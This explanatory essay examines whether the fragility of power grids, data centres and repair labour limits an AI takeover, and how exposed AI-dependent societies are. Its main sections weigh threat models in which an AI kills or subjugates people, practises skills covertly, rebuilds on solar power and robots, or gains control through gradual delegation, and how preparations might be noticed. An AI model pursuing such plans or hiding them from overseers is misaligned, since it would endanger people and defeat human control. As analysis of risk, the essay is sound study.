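# How fragile infrastructure limits AI takeover and exposes societies that depend on AI

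## What AI runs on, and the two questions its fragility raises

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as ChatGPT and Claude are computer programs that run on specialised chips in large data centres. These data centres draw electricity from power grids and reach users through cables and radio masts. People build, operate and repair all this equipment, and storms, accidents, attacks and ordinary faults can break it.

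The fragility of the equipment AI runs on raises two questions. The first is whether it makes an AI takeover less plausible. Some researchers fear such a takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control over human affairs against people's will, whether or not they kill people. The second is how well a society that relies heavily on AI services would withstand losing them. The same blackout can make people less worried about a takeover and more worried about depending on AI.

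### One request, from the phone to the power plant

Suppose someone types a 100-word question into a free chatbot. The message travels by radio or cable to a local exchange, then along optical fibre to a data centre, perhaps in another country. People do much of the upkeep on this route by hand. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee debate when machines could take over such work. Lee, a technology journalist, mentions the people who climb telephone poles to replace fibre and move through crawl spaces to connect it. Ships' crews mend the cables on the seabed. *Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026), a study from the data-centre advisory firm Uptime Institute, identifies fibre and cable faults as the leading cause of publicly reported IT outages in 2025.

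Inside the data centre, network equipment passes the message to a server with several graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do the arithmetic. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), a guide from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that one reply takes around 100 trillion calculations. A reply uses about 0.6 watt-hours of energy, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. A microwave oven uses more in ten seconds. Technicians replace the chips, memory and network cards that fail.

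The chips turn their electricity into heat. At modern sites, a liquid coolant flows through metal plates in the server racks and passes the heat to water, which releases it outdoors. Less than half of an AI data centre's power goes to the chips, according to Ostrovsky, and cooling takes a large part of the rest. Mechanics maintain the pumps and chillers, and a single mistake can cause an outage. In late 2025, a procedural error during cooling maintenance at a CyrusOne data centre caused an 11-hour outage that disrupted trading on CME Group's exchanges.

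The site also needs electricity. If the grid fails, a bank of batteries called an uninterruptible power supply (UPS) carries the site for minutes, during which generators have to start and a transfer switch has to move the load to them. Electricians and generator mechanics maintain this equipment, and drivers bring the diesel. Grid power travels from a power plant over transmission lines to a substation outside the fence, where transformers lower its voltage. Line crews repair the wires, control-room operators keep supply matched to demand from moment to moment, and plant staff depend on pipeline workers, miners or fuel suppliers.

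Protective equipment is a common point of failure. Donnellan and colleagues found that 39% of operators who had suffered a significant power-related outage named UPS failure as one of the most common causes, ahead of transfer switches and generators. A well-equipped data centre should keep running through a grid failure unless the switchover to backup power fails or the blackout delays diesel deliveries.

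People cause faults as well as fixing them. In the same survey, 92% of respondents said human error had contributed at least a little to their serious outages. An AI that ran its sites without staff would lose the repair crews but also avoid some of the mistakes people make. For now, operators want more staff. Uptime Institute's *Global Data Center Survey 2026* reports that hiring is getting harder and that the need for electrical skills in particular is growing.

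### How much power, and in how few places

A single AI reply uses very little electricity, but the total is large. The International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* puts data centres' consumption at 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, 17% more than the year before, and projects about 950 terawatt-hours for 2030, about 3% of the world's electricity. Consumption at AI-focused sites grew by 50% in 2025. Ostrovsky estimates that AI computing alone drew tens of gigawatts worldwide in mid-2026, comparable to the peak demand of New York State. AI-focused sites are also difficult to supply because their servers' load repeatedly swings by more than half of rated capacity within a second. Operators are adding batteries to smooth these swings.

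A handful of places account for much of this. In late November 2026 Epoch AI, which tracks construction through satellite images and permits, listed 99 AI data centres with a combined capacity of 20.4 gigawatts, nearly twice New York City's peak demand. Computing equipment accounts for 15.7 gigawatts of that, including 4.4 gigawatts at the five largest sites. The largest, Colossus 2 in Memphis, draws about 1.2 gigawatts. Texas has 15 of the listed sites, and Ohio and Virginia have seven each. The list is incomplete. In September, when it covered 86 sites, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put their share of the world's AI computing capacity at 44%.

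Ownership is even more concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held an estimated 71% of AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the capacity added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

### Redundancy and its limits

Engineers guard against breakdowns with redundancy, which means installing more equipment than the job needs so that a spare can take over. A data centre may have two power feeds and an extra generator, and a cloud company may run the same service from several cities. Redundancy is expensive. The IEA calculates that a data centre that makes its own electricity from gas must build 30% to 70% more generating capacity than its demand to have a reliable supply. Some AI companies have economised. Donnellan and colleagues describe large training sites built quickly on designs like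 those of cryptocurrency mines, with relatively little resilience, though they see newer sites moving towards higher standards.

The value of a backup depends on whether it fails independently of the system it backs up. Suppose two sites can each carry a service alone, and each is down 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year. If their failures are independent, both are down together 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of the time, or about 53 minutes a year. If instead all the downtime comes from one cause, such as a substation that feeds both sites or a faulty update that both install, they are down together close to 1% of the time, and the second site barely reduces outages. When one shared cause takes down several supposedly independent systems, engineers call it a common-cause failure.

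Most real pairs lie somewhere between. Let *p* be the share of time each site is down, and let *β* be the fraction of that downtime that comes from a shared cause. Both sites are down whenever the shared cause strikes, and also when two separate faults happen to coincide:

P(both down) ≈ *βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)²

With *p* at 1%, this gives:

| Fraction of downtime with a shared cause (*β*) | Both sites down | Hours a year |
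|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 0.9 |
| 1% | 0.02% | 1.7 |
| 10% | 0.11% | 9.5 |
| 100% | 1% | 88 |

So if just a hundredth of the downtime has a shared cause, the time without service doubles. A third independent site would cut the 53 minutes to about half a minute, but if a tenth of the downtime has a cause common to all the sites, the time without service cannot fall below 0.1%, however many sites there are.

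Shared causes of failure are also easy to miss. Spreading a service over several locations protects it against the loss of one building, but Donnellan and colleagues warn that the software that synchronises the locations can introduce weaknesses that nobody notices. In their survey, 83% of operators said their risk assessments covered data-centre operations, but only 39% said they covered systemic risk from third parties.

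Average downtime also hides how long each repair takes. A site that fails for an hour every four days and a site that fails for three and a half days once a year are both down about 1% of the time, but batteries and generators may cover the hour and run out during the longer failure. Engineers can often undo a software error within hours. Physical damage takes longer to repair, and Donnellan and colleagues partly blame broken fibre and subsea cables for a two-year rise in the share of outages lasting more than 48 hours, though 55% of publicly reported outages still end within twelve hours. Heavy grid equipment takes longer still. Kauf (2026), in *Key questions on energy and AI*, a presentation for the IEA, reports waits of years for transformers, gas turbines and grid connections. Those waits are for new projects, and a utility with a spare can replace failed equipment much faster. But spares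 and crews are shared too, so a shock that destroys twenty transformers at once leaves most of their owners waiting.

### Extinction, loss of control and disruption

How much this fragility counts against an AI catastrophe depends on the kind of catastrophe, and extinction would require the most of an AI. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, describes how he and two colleagues examined nuclear war, engineered pathogens and climate change as ways an AI might kill everyone. They concluded that the AI would need four things: the objective of causing extinction, control of the key physical systems, the ability to win human help and hide its actions, and the ability to keep running without people. The last is necessary because some people would still be alive after society began to collapse, and killing them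 would take further work. Cotra, an AI researcher, likewise thinks extinction seems to require what she calls self-sufficient AI, which would have the machines and industry to maintain itself and grow without human labour. Fragile infrastructure is therefore a serious obstacle to extinction by AI as long as people do the repairs.

Loss of control requires much less than killing everyone. *Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress* (2024), a paper in *Science*, lists an "irreversible loss of human control" over autonomous AI as a danger separate from misuse and social harm, and the blog Cold Takes describes AI systems "disempowering humans entirely". The Netherlands, a country of about nine million people, surrendered in May 1940 after German bombers killed roughly a thousand people in Rotterdam, and Dutch workers kept running Dutch power stations under the occupation. An AI in the occupier's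 position would not need to replace the power-line crews, but it would need their obedience, which may be hard to get and keep.

Disruption differs in kind from takeover. Services stop, people suffer and some may die, but people keep the power to decide what happens next and to make repairs. Disruption does not require a hostile AI.

### Decay, shocks and foresight

Arguments that infrastructure will save people from AI tend to run together three claims that need separate evidence.

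According to a post from AI Impacts, a group that studies the long-run effects of AI, infrastructure decays without people. Power plants need operators and spare parts, GPUs last perhaps five to seven years, and the chip supply chain relies on skills that engineers learn from one another and rarely write down. An AI that killed everyone today would therefore probably doom itself, so "Both sides could lose." This is strong evidence against sudden extermination by an AI with no replacement for human labour, but it has little bearing on an AI that keeps people alive and working.

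Another claim is that shocks can break infrastructure even when every worker is on the job. Outages are common enough to establish this. Half of the operators in Uptime's 2025 survey had suffered an impactful outage within three years, and the IEA notes that data centres have been attacked in conflict zones. It is much harder to determine whether a shock could disable AI broadly and for long. That depends on whether many facilities could fail from the same cause and how long repairs would take, and counts of ordinary outages provide little evidence about either.

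The remaining claim is the objection that an AI able to foresee decay or shocks would change its plans. A reader of the AI Impacts post complained that it made no attempt to "think from the AI's perspective" and so missed obvious ways around the obstacles. The complaint has force, because a capable system could wait until robots do the maintenance, recruit people to do it, or spread copies of itself across many sites. But foresight does not remove the obstacles. No one can choose when a storm comes, and preparing for one takes generators, spare parts and buildings. AI Impacts had already pointed out that an AI rehearsing chip manufacture or grid maintenance would be easier to catch than one that merely lied about its aims. The need to prepare therefore delays the AI and exposes it to discovery. How much protection that gives depends on whether anyone is watching and whether the preparations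 look any different from the ordinary growth of the industry.

### Who is hurt more

Even a shock that no AI foresaw protects people only if it hurts the AI more than it hurts them. One such shock could be a power failure during a struggle with a rogue AI, an AI system acting outside the control of its developers and users. The online essay *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* argues that an AI that cannot replace all humans stays vulnerable because it needs a constant supply of electricity and humans do not. The point about humans is true of their bodies but much less true of cities, where electricity pumps water, chills food and medicines, and runs hospitals.

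An AI may even have the advantage in the first days of a blackout, because data centres have batteries and generators and most homes have neither. It would also be hard to cut power to a region's data centres without cutting it to the people who live there. Kauf counts 21 large AI data centres under construction in the United States, 19 of them within 65 kilometres of a city of at least 100,000 people. The advantage shifts towards people as the fuel runs out, because the data centres then depend on them for deliveries and repairs. People can restart a grid without an AI's help if enough of them are alive, organised and trained.

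People fare better if a fault or a deliberate shutdown takes out chips or data centres but leaves the grid intact, because the AI loses its means of acting while taps and refrigerators keep working. Such a loss is easier to imagine because computing is concentrated in a few very large sites, although a rogue AI might get by on a small part of the capacity elsewhere.

That advantage shrinks with AI dependence, which means relying on AI services for tasks that people or older systems can no longer readily take back. Losing an AI service may be only a nuisance for a hospital that has kept its paper procedures and the staff who know them, but it is more serious for one that has lost both. If a utility came to rely on AI to find faults and dispatch its crews, an outage at the data centre would slow repairs to the data centre's own power lines.

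## If everyone who runs the infrastructure died

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), an online list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that losing a conflict with a very powerful AI looks at least as deadly as everybody on Earth "suddenly falls over dead within the same second." AI Impacts took the image literally and considered what would happen to the AI afterwards. Its essay, *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* ("TAI" stands for transformative AI), amounts to this argument:

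1. People do the work that keeps an AI's power and chips going, and if everyone dies, that work stops at once.
2. An AI that has never done the whole job itself cannot be confident of managing it.
3. An AI with long-term goals has to survive in order to pursue them.

An AI that killed everyone before showing it could replace them would therefore risk its own survival. AI Impacts calls this a potential murder-suicide and denies that it is a natural route to lasting power.

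Today's AI needs people, so the argument depends on whether a future AI could be confident of replacing them. Yudkowsky thinks it could. In *AGI Ruin*, the AI first acquires "overpowering capabilities independent of human infrastructure", for example through nanotechnology, and only later kills people. A commenter on the AI Impacts essay similarly argues that anything able to kill everyone in an instant has presumably secured its independence already. So the essay's argument holds against an AI that attacks before it can replace people, but it doesn't refute Yudkowsky's full scenario. The post *One does not simply replace the humans* disputes that independence would be easy to achieve. If an AI has no fast, hidden way to become independent, it has to build ordinary industry or keep using the industry that people run.

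### Four objections

One objection AI Impacts considers to its own argument is that an AI might work out every necessary skill alone. AI Impacts grants this, but thinks the AI would have to try the skills out to know that it had them. Robots with good hands wouldn't be enough, since most people have good hands and still need years of training to do skilled work. One commenter thinks an AI that could see and handle objects as well as people do could probably learn any human craft. That is probably right given enough time, but an AI that had just killed its maintenance staff might not have much.

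An AI could avoid that problem by practising beforehand. AI Impacts expects people to notice, but worries that they might request the practice themselves, for instance by asking an AI to design von Neumann probes, which are spacecraft that build copies of themselves. An AI could also practise through ordinary commercial work, such as running a chip factory or a utility's fleet of repair robots, which would look like normal business to everyone involved. Preparing in secret is harder. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* describes an AI that rules one country through human puppets and spends around a year there having robots build more robots. The post identifies chip factories as the main difficulty and says the country is most exposed to attack during that year. A year also looks optimistic, since people usually take several years to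 build one advanced chip factory.

An AI might instead force or persuade the skilled workers to carry on until it had learned their jobs. AI Impacts replies that the AI would need the cooperation of all the relevant people worldwide, which is much harder to get than that of a chosen few. *Developing contingency plans to protect vital sectors in extreme pandemics* (Mulhall, Ozbek and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the United States would need at least about 660,000 workers in energy alone to meet basic needs. An AI that cared only about its data centres could manage with fewer, but it would also need chipmakers abroad.

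Still, this is the weakest of AI Impacts' answers. Employers already coordinate these workers by paying them, and a line worker does not need to know who or what issued the work order. One commenter expects that an expanding AI would use the fewest resources by keeping some humans around for generations. That may well be true, but in that scenario, not everyone dies at once.

The last objection is that the AI might not care whether it survives. AI Impacts answers that its argument fails for an AI without long-term goals, but that such an AI also has less reason to seek power or kill everyone. It admits that some people do commit murder-suicide. The possibility of a simple mistake is harder to dismiss. A commenter imagines a successor to ChaosGPT, a 2023 experiment in which a user told an AI agent to destroy humanity. The successor seizes computers, communications and power without thinking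 ahead, does terrible damage, and later finds that nobody is left to do maintenance. The AI Impacts argument offers no protection against this kind of carelessness, because it relies on the AI considering the consequences before it acts.

### How long an unattended grid would run

How much time the AI would have depends mostly on the electricity supply. According to *Data-driven Operation of the Resilient Electric Grid* (2020), most work on grid resilience deals with extreme weather or cyberattacks and very little with the loss of staff, although experienced operators are hard to replace. One of the more detailed public timelines comes from a question-and-answer column about zombies, *When the zombies take over how long till the electricity fails* (2004). In it, Una, an engineer who had spent many months in power-plant control rooms, estimated what would happen if the staff of the American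 and Canadian grids disappeared within a few hours.

Coal plants would have trouble first. Bulldozers push coal from an outdoor pile onto a conveyor, which fills bunkers inside the plant. Full bunkers hold enough coal for eight hours to a little over a day, but output could start to fall after two to four hours. Coal-plant operators also have to respond to a critical alarm every one to three hours on average. Gas turbines need less attention, and Una worked at a plant where they ran almost unattended for three days at a time. The turbines depend on pipelines, though, which would probably hold their pressure for only one to three days.

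Small local grids with their own solar panels or wind turbines, batteries and automatic controls would last longest. National Geographic's *Preparing for the Zombie Apocalypse* (2013) suggests that a well-equipped one could run for days, weeks or possibly years. The table combines the two sets of estimates and assumes that nothing around each power source has failed.

| Source of power | How long it might run without staff | What would stop it |
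|---|---|---|
| Coal plant | 12 to 18 hours | Empty bunkers, unanswered alarms |
| Backup diesel generator | One or two days | Lack of fuel, oil and upkeep |
| Combined-cycle gas plant | A day or two | Complex controls, falling pipeline pressure |
| Simple gas turbine | About three days | Falling pipeline pressure |
| Nuclear plant | A few days to a week | A fault that needs an operator |
| Hydroelectric plant | Days to weeks | Equipment failure |
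| Solar or wind with batteries | Days to possibly years | Worn or broken parts |

In practice most of these plants would stop sooner, because the grid connects them. When one plant shuts down, voltage drops elsewhere and protective devices disconnect more of the network. In August 2003, such a cascade cut off more than 265 North American power plants within a few hours, even though control-room operators were trying to prevent it. Una credits operators with saving an island of nearly 6,000 megawatts in western New York, which later helped restart the rest of the grid.

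Una expected that with nobody at work, scattered blackouts would begin within four to six hours and most of the United States and Canada would lose power within 24. Nuclear plants would shut down when the grid failed, despite having ample fuel. Losing outside power usually shuts down the reactor and starts the backup supply, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Issue 47*.

The 24-hour figure is an old but informed guess. Coal supplied about half of American electricity in 2004 and now supplies less than a fifth, while gas has become the largest source. The weak point has therefore shifted from coal conveyors towards gas pipelines, and there are many more solar panels and batteries. But the figure depends mainly on how failures spread through a connected grid, and National Geographic also expected fossil-fuel plants to shut down within a day.

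If everyone who runs the infrastructure died at noon on a Monday, grid power would be gone in most places by Tuesday. Data centres' batteries would last minutes and their generators perhaps another day or two, so most of the world's AI computing would have stopped by Thursday. Sites with unusually large fuel tanks or their own solar panels would run longer.

The grid would not come back by itself either. Most power plants need electricity to start, so engineers first start a plant that needs no outside power and use it to start others, a procedure called a black start. After the blackout of November 1965, which left over 30 million people without power, the process began with a 12-megawatt gas generator in Southampton, New York. It was enough to bring power plants on Long Island back, as Practical Engineering's *What Is A Black Start Of The Power Grid?* (2022) describes. If everyone who runs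 the infrastructure died, there would be no crew to start such a generator or check damaged equipment.

The scenario so far assumes empty control rooms, but an AI that had broken into the plants' computers could do much of the operators' work. It could respond to alarms, cut off districts to reduce demand and split the grid into islands so that one failure did not spread. Una also considered a slower disaster in which human operators had time to take such steps. In that case, coal plants had perhaps 45 to 60 days of fuel on site, which they could stretch to six months or more by reducing output. Nuclear plants could run for a year or longer, and hydroelectric plants could run until an essential part failed.

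Even then, somebody would have to drive the bulldozers at the coal plants. Reactors need refuelling every 18 to 24 months, and Mulhall and colleagues point out that this brings hundreds of specialised workers to one site. A well-prepared AI might therefore have months, or even a year or two, compared with days for an unprepared one. It would still need machines to do the manual work before that time ran out.

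These figures also matter for a society that depends on AI. If a utility handed its control rooms to an AI and let its experienced operators go, a sudden failure of the AI would leave the plants unattended even though no one had died. Mulhall and colleagues think that even today an extreme pandemic could exhaust the supply of control-room staff within weeks, because one infection can send a whole shift into quarantine. A blackout would then quickly disrupt the water system. National Geographic notes that San Diego's sewage pumps backed up after less than 12 hours without power during the 2011 Southern California blackout.

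### Rebuilding from scraps

A reader accused AI Impacts of overlooking workarounds. Solar power is the best example, since a grid failure would not affect an AI that never needed the grid.

Suppose everyone dies and one AI, about as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, survives on a single chip with a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots. The robots collect more chips and panels, and each new set runs another copy of the AI. If one robot breaks, the other repairs it. Solar panels can last 30 years. Chips might last far longer than the five to seven years AI Impacts allows if the AI kept them cool and free of dust. The AI could also salvage hundreds of millions of chips from homes and data centres.

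The AI would then have decades to learn how to make new chips. It could use slower and simpler methods than today's factories, which have to compete on cost. Student-built robots costing about $20,000 can already cook a meal under remote control, so the robots in this scenario don't need to be extraordinary.

An AI relying on solar panels would need about ten of them, plus batteries, to run one data-centre GPU around the clock. The GPU can draw 700 watts, while a 400-watt panel averages perhaps 70 watts over days, nights and seasons. Today's strongest models need several GPUs, and a server with eight draws around 10 kilowatts, which takes nearly 150 panels. A small part of a solar farm could supply that, so the idea is not absurd, but an AI that had used gigawatts of data centres would be starting again with a few kilowatts. Many home solar systems also switch off when the grid fails. A good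 electrician could work around that, and presumably so could the AI if its robots were skilful enough.

The opposing view is that all this equipment depends on trade. Robots need motors, bearings and sensors from many factories, and those factories need parts and materials from others. A catastrophe that wiped out humanity would end that trade, and robots might wear out long before they could make their own replacements. Even if some robots survived, the AI would have little computing power to solve its problems, and recovery could take centuries.

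This counterargument is decisive against an AI that relies on the grid. It is weaker against one that already has solar power and working robots, which could keep running on salvaged parts for years. Its success would then depend mostly on how many robots it had. One bad fall could end the project if there were only two, but accidents would matter much less with a thousand robots spread over many places and able to repair one another. The AI Impacts argument therefore weakens as capable robots become common. But even an AI with a reasonable chance of rebuilding would run a smaller risk by waiting, unless people were likely to discover it or build a rival in the meantime.

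### RAND's extinction study

RAND's 2025 study of extinction also found that an AI would have to operate without people, though the study looked at weapons first. Vermeer's team started with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They asked only whether an AI could cause human extinction, not whether it would try.

Vermeer writes in Scientific American that even if an AI fired all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads, some people would probably survive, because humans are spread so widely and the explosions could not ruin all the farmland.

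The team was more worried about disease. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand survivors might be enough for the species to recover. But the team thought a combination of pathogens could probably come close to 100% lethality, and that the AI would then still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves.

Ordinary climate change would not cause extinction either. Industrial greenhouse gases much more potent than carbon dioxide could in principle make the planet uninhabitable, if an AI had them produced on an enormous scale and evaded international monitoring.

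The original hypothesis therefore did not quite hold. Vermeer concludes that causing human extinction would be very hard but not impossible, and that none of the scenarios could happen by accident. To cause extinction, an AI would have to meet all four of the team's requirements.

An AI trying to kill everyone would need the last of these, the ability to carry on without people, well before everyone was dead. If 99.99% of Americans died, about 34,000 would remain, scattered across the country, and few of them would know how to run a power plant. The grid would have failed long before the death toll got that high. Unless the AI had already replaced the workers who run the grid, it would lose most of its electricity before it had found the isolated survivors.

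A good reply to this is that an AI already in control need not hurry. The study mostly describes an attack on people who are still free to resist. If an AI had first gained control that people could not take back, it could keep them working for decades while it built the robots it would need to survive without them, and decide their fate afterwards.

The reply assumes that the AI can keep control for all that time, while the people it rules still supply its power and spare parts. That may be true. But the danger then lies in the takeover rather than the killing, and we can learn little from a study of extinction about how hard a takeover would be.

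A system smarter than the researchers might also find a method outside the three they examined. No study could rule that out, so it is a reason for caution about RAND's conclusion more than evidence against it.

### Takeover with everyone still at work

The argument from failing infrastructure applies much less to an AI that keeps people alive. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* concedes that an AI could rule the world without robots by enslaving people, and would need robots only to rule without people.

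AI may not need violence to take over. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes how people could gradually hand decisions to AI until they had no realistic way to take them back, while remaining alive and even prosperous. Human crews would keep the power stations running throughout.

*Takeover Not Required*, an essay by one author at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that people should expect this by default. "Humans will hand over the keys, willingly and enthusiastically," it predicts, because AI works. In 2016, an AI from Google's DeepMind laboratory cut the energy Google used to cool its servers by 40%, and gains like that soon become the standard everyone has to meet.

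In the essay's example, two investment firms have equally good trading AIs. One firm has a team that checks each recommendation, and the other simply follows its AI. If the AI is better than human traders, the second firm makes far more trades and far more money. If the same thing happens across the economy, the AI most capable of taking over is likely to be one that already runs much of it.

Going back would then be painful. If a hospital saves 100 lives a week without AI and 200 with it, switching the AI off means 100 more deaths a week, whatever people thought of the old standard a year earlier. MIRI gives the example of 1931, when the US government considered cutting off the nation's electricity for two minutes to honour Thomas Edison, who had just died. Critics objected to the expense and the danger, and President Hoover settled for a voluntary one-minute dimming of the lights.

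This seems a better account of how control might pass to AI than any sudden attack, but it proves less than MIRI wants. A firm that doesn't check its AI's work will also miss the AI's worst mistakes, and a few of those could wipe out the firm's advantage. Regulation also stops some industries from adopting whatever is most profitable. According to NRC's *Issue 17*, American nuclear plants are not allowed to operate unless outside power is available, even though they generate plenty of their own. Regulators could similarly require human operators, if they did so before the operators were gone.

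If people hand decisions over to an AI, human crews still do the repairs, and they have leverage because they could refuse to work. But a refusal works only if enough workers join it, and their own neighbours might be the first to lose electricity. The workers would also have to agree that something was wrong, which is harder when the AI has kept the electricity on for years.

Sienicki and Sienicki accept that delegation alone does not disempower people, as long as they keep effective decision rights and ways to replace the system. At a power company, that would mean having staff who can still run the control room themselves and who practise often enough to do so in an emergency.

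## An extreme solar storm

A power grid can also fail when all its workers are on the job. A solar storm can strain grids on several continents within hours, whereas hurricanes and earthquakes usually hit one region, which can bring in crews and spare parts from elsewhere. Solar storms are hardest on high-voltage transformers, the large, often custom-built devices that change voltage between parts of the transmission grid. These transformers are among the slowest parts of a grid to replace.

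### From the Sun to a transformer

Space weather means disturbances from the Sun that affect the Earth's magnetic field, satellites and long conductors. The worst storms start with a coronal mass ejection, a cloud of magnetised gas that can weigh ten billion tonnes and leave the Sun at more than 1,000 kilometres a second. The cloud does most harm if its magnetic field points south, opposite to the Earth's, when it arrives. The two fields then link up, and energy pours into the space around the planet. Electric currents in the upper atmosphere grow and shift, which makes the magnetic field at the ground change from minute to minute.

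A changing magnetic field creates an electric field, which is how a generator works. During a solar storm this happens in the ground, and the strength of the electric field depends heavily on the type of rock. The field is weak in wet sediment, which conducts well, and strong in resistive rock like that of the Appalachians. Love, Lucas and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Mapping a Carrington storm* that a repeat of the great storm of 1859 would produce a peak of about 30 volts per kilometre in one part of Virginia and 0.05 in another.

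A power line gives the current an easier path than the rock. The current runs along the line, down through an earthed transformer at one end, back through the ground and up through another transformer. Engineers call it a geomagnetically induced current (GIC). Suppose, for illustration, that a field of 5 volts per kilometre points along a straight line 200 kilometres long, and that the whole loop has a resistance of 5 ohms:

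voltage = 5 V/km × 200 km = 1,000 V

current = 1,000 V ÷ 5 Ω = 200 A

These inputs are severe but plausible. Love and colleagues expect fields above 5 volts per kilometre at many places in the American East and Midwest, and Physics World's *New map pinpoints US power lines susceptible to space weather super storms* mentions line voltages approaching 1,000 volts. A line at right angles to the field would pick up almost no voltage. The field also varies along a line's length, so an extreme value at one spot is a poor guide to the voltage across the whole line.

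Two hundred amperes is a small current for a big power line, but the GIC flows in the same direction for minutes at a time, while the grid's current alternates 50 or 60 times a second. The magnetism in a transformer's iron core swings back and forth with each cycle. The GIC pushes that swing off centre, so that for half of each cycle the iron can hold no more magnetism, which is called half-cycle saturation. The transformer then draws far more current to magnetise its core, distorts the smooth wave of the grid's voltage, and leaks magnetism into nearby steel parts, which heat up.

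### Voltage collapse and overheating

Saturated transformers use up reactive power, the share of a grid's power that builds magnetic fields and does no useful work. Grids need the right amount of it to hold their voltage, so if many transformers saturate together, voltage sags across a region. The distorted waves can also trip protective relays, which may disconnect equipment that was holding the voltage up. The grid then collapses, but most of the equipment survives, and operators can usually restore power within hours or days with a black start.

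Overheating is slower and does lasting damage. Rivers, Gajewski and Denkenberger (2024), in *Global transformer overheating from geomagnetic storms*, calculate the temperature of the hottest steel part with this formula:

T = T\*(I) × (1 − e^(−t/τ)) + T_oil

Here T\*(I) is the temperature rise that the part would reach if a GIC of size I never stopped, and t is how long the current has been flowing. The transformer's thermal time constant, τ, is the time the part takes to reach 63% of that rise. T_oil is the temperature of the oil that cools the part, which the model sets at 90°C during a severe storm. Rivers and colleagues took T\* and τ from industry data on 42 types of transformer. They treat a transformer as failed once it passes a temperature limit that depends on its age: 180°C up to 25 years, 160°C up to 40 years and 140°C beyond that. In their American data, 39% of transformers were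 more than 40 years old.

For example, a current might eventually add 80°C, with a time constant of ten minutes (both values are made up). After five minutes the part is at about 121°C, which is safe for a transformer of any age. After ten minutes it reaches 141°C, just too hot for the oldest. After half an hour it reaches 166°C, and only transformers under 25 years old are within their limit. In *Summary of space weather worst-case environments*, a report by British experts, Hapgood, Horne and Angling (2026) expect the worst single spike of a storm to last one to five minutes, with many smaller spikes over hours or days. So the highest peak, which gets most of the attention, may do less damage than a sustained moderate current.

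A quick grid collapse can protect the transformers, because they barely heat up once the grid's alternating current stops flowing through them. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for grids, concluded in 2012 that the most likely serious result of an extreme storm was voltage collapse, which would cause a large but fairly short blackout. Forecasts of months without power depend on the grid staying up long enough for its transformers to burn.

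### The storms of 1859, 1989 and 2024

On 1 September 1859 the British astronomer Richard Carrington saw a bright flare on the Sun, and about 18 hours later a magnetic storm reached the Earth. Power grids did not yet exist, but telegraph operators reported sparks, fires and electric shocks, according to the US Geological Survey (USGS, 2025), and people saw auroras as far south as Havana.

In March 1989 a weaker storm brought down the Hydro-Québec grid in about ninety seconds. It left more than six million people without power for about nine hours (Verma, Bor and colleagues, *A State-Level Assessment of Space Weather Impact on the Virginia Power Grid*, 2026). The storm also produced strong electric fields further south, with peaks of about 22 volts per kilometre in Maine and 19 in Virginia, compared with less than 0.02 in Idaho (Space Weather Archive, *Mapping a Magnetic Superstorm*, 2022).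 The American grid stayed up, but the storm ruined a main transformer at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey. The plant was back in about six weeks only because a cancelled plant on the other side of the country had a suitable spare.

Damage can also appear late. A storm in October 2003 briefly blacked out part of Malmö in Sweden, and South African engineers found failing transformers in the months that followed. Hapgood and colleagues list premature ageing of transformers among the likely effects of a severe storm.

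The storm of May 2024, often called the Gannon storm, was the strongest in about twenty years. It did not damage the British grid. In New Zealand, the network operator kept the power on and disconnected selected lines to reduce the currents the storm induced in the network. The storm had a greater effect on satellite navigation. American farmers reported tractors driving in circles and about $500 million in losses, according to the consultancy Korn Ferry.

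No modern grid has faced a storm like the one in 1859. Weaker storms have caused one big blackout, which ended the same day, and ruined a handful of transformers. This record is only mildly reassuring, because Love and colleagues estimate that a repeat of 1859 would produce ground fields about 55% stronger than those of 1989. Damage could grow faster than the field does, since a transformer withstands heating well until it passes its temperature limit.

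### How often such a storm comes

Only one storm of this size is on record with any precision, so statisticians estimate the chance of another by fitting a curve to the many smaller storms and extending it. The estimate depends heavily on which curve they choose. In *Extreme geomagnetic storms*, Riley and Love (2017) found a 10.3% chance of a storm like 1859's within ten years using a power law, under which extreme events become rarer only slowly. The chance dropped to 3.0% when they used a lognormal curve, which falls faster.

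The most quoted estimate is Riley's earlier one, from 2012, of 12% per decade. David Roodman, a researcher working for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated between practically zero and 11.6%. A University of Warwick analysis covered by EarthSky used magnetic records from Britain and Australia going back 14 solar cycles, of about 11 years each, and estimated 0.7% a year.

| Estimate | Chance in ten years | Average gap between storms |
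|---|---|---|
| Riley, 2012 | 12% | 80 years |
| Riley and Love, power law | 10.3% (0.9% to 18.7%) | 90 years |
| University of Warwick, 2020 | 7% | 140 years |
| Riley and Love, lognormal | 3.0% (0.6% to 9.0%) | 330 years |

Hapgood and colleagues put the chance of an extreme solar storm at 3% to 12% per decade, which means a 9% to 32% chance of at least one in thirty years. Even the lower figure is too high to ignore. But some statistical models give less than 2% per decade, and nobody has enough data to rule them out.

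Storms like the one in 1989 are more common. They occur about once every four solar cycles, or 45 years, according to *Magnetic storms and geoelectric hazards* (Love, Bedrosian and colleagues, 2026). A once-a-century storm is weaker than the 1859 storm. *Extreme-event magnetic storm probabilities derived from rank statistics of historical Dst intensities* (2021) estimates that it would be only 17% stronger than the 1989 storm, on a standard index of how much a storm weakens the magnetic field near the equator. Recent reconstructions put the 1859 storm at least 40% above the 1989 storm.

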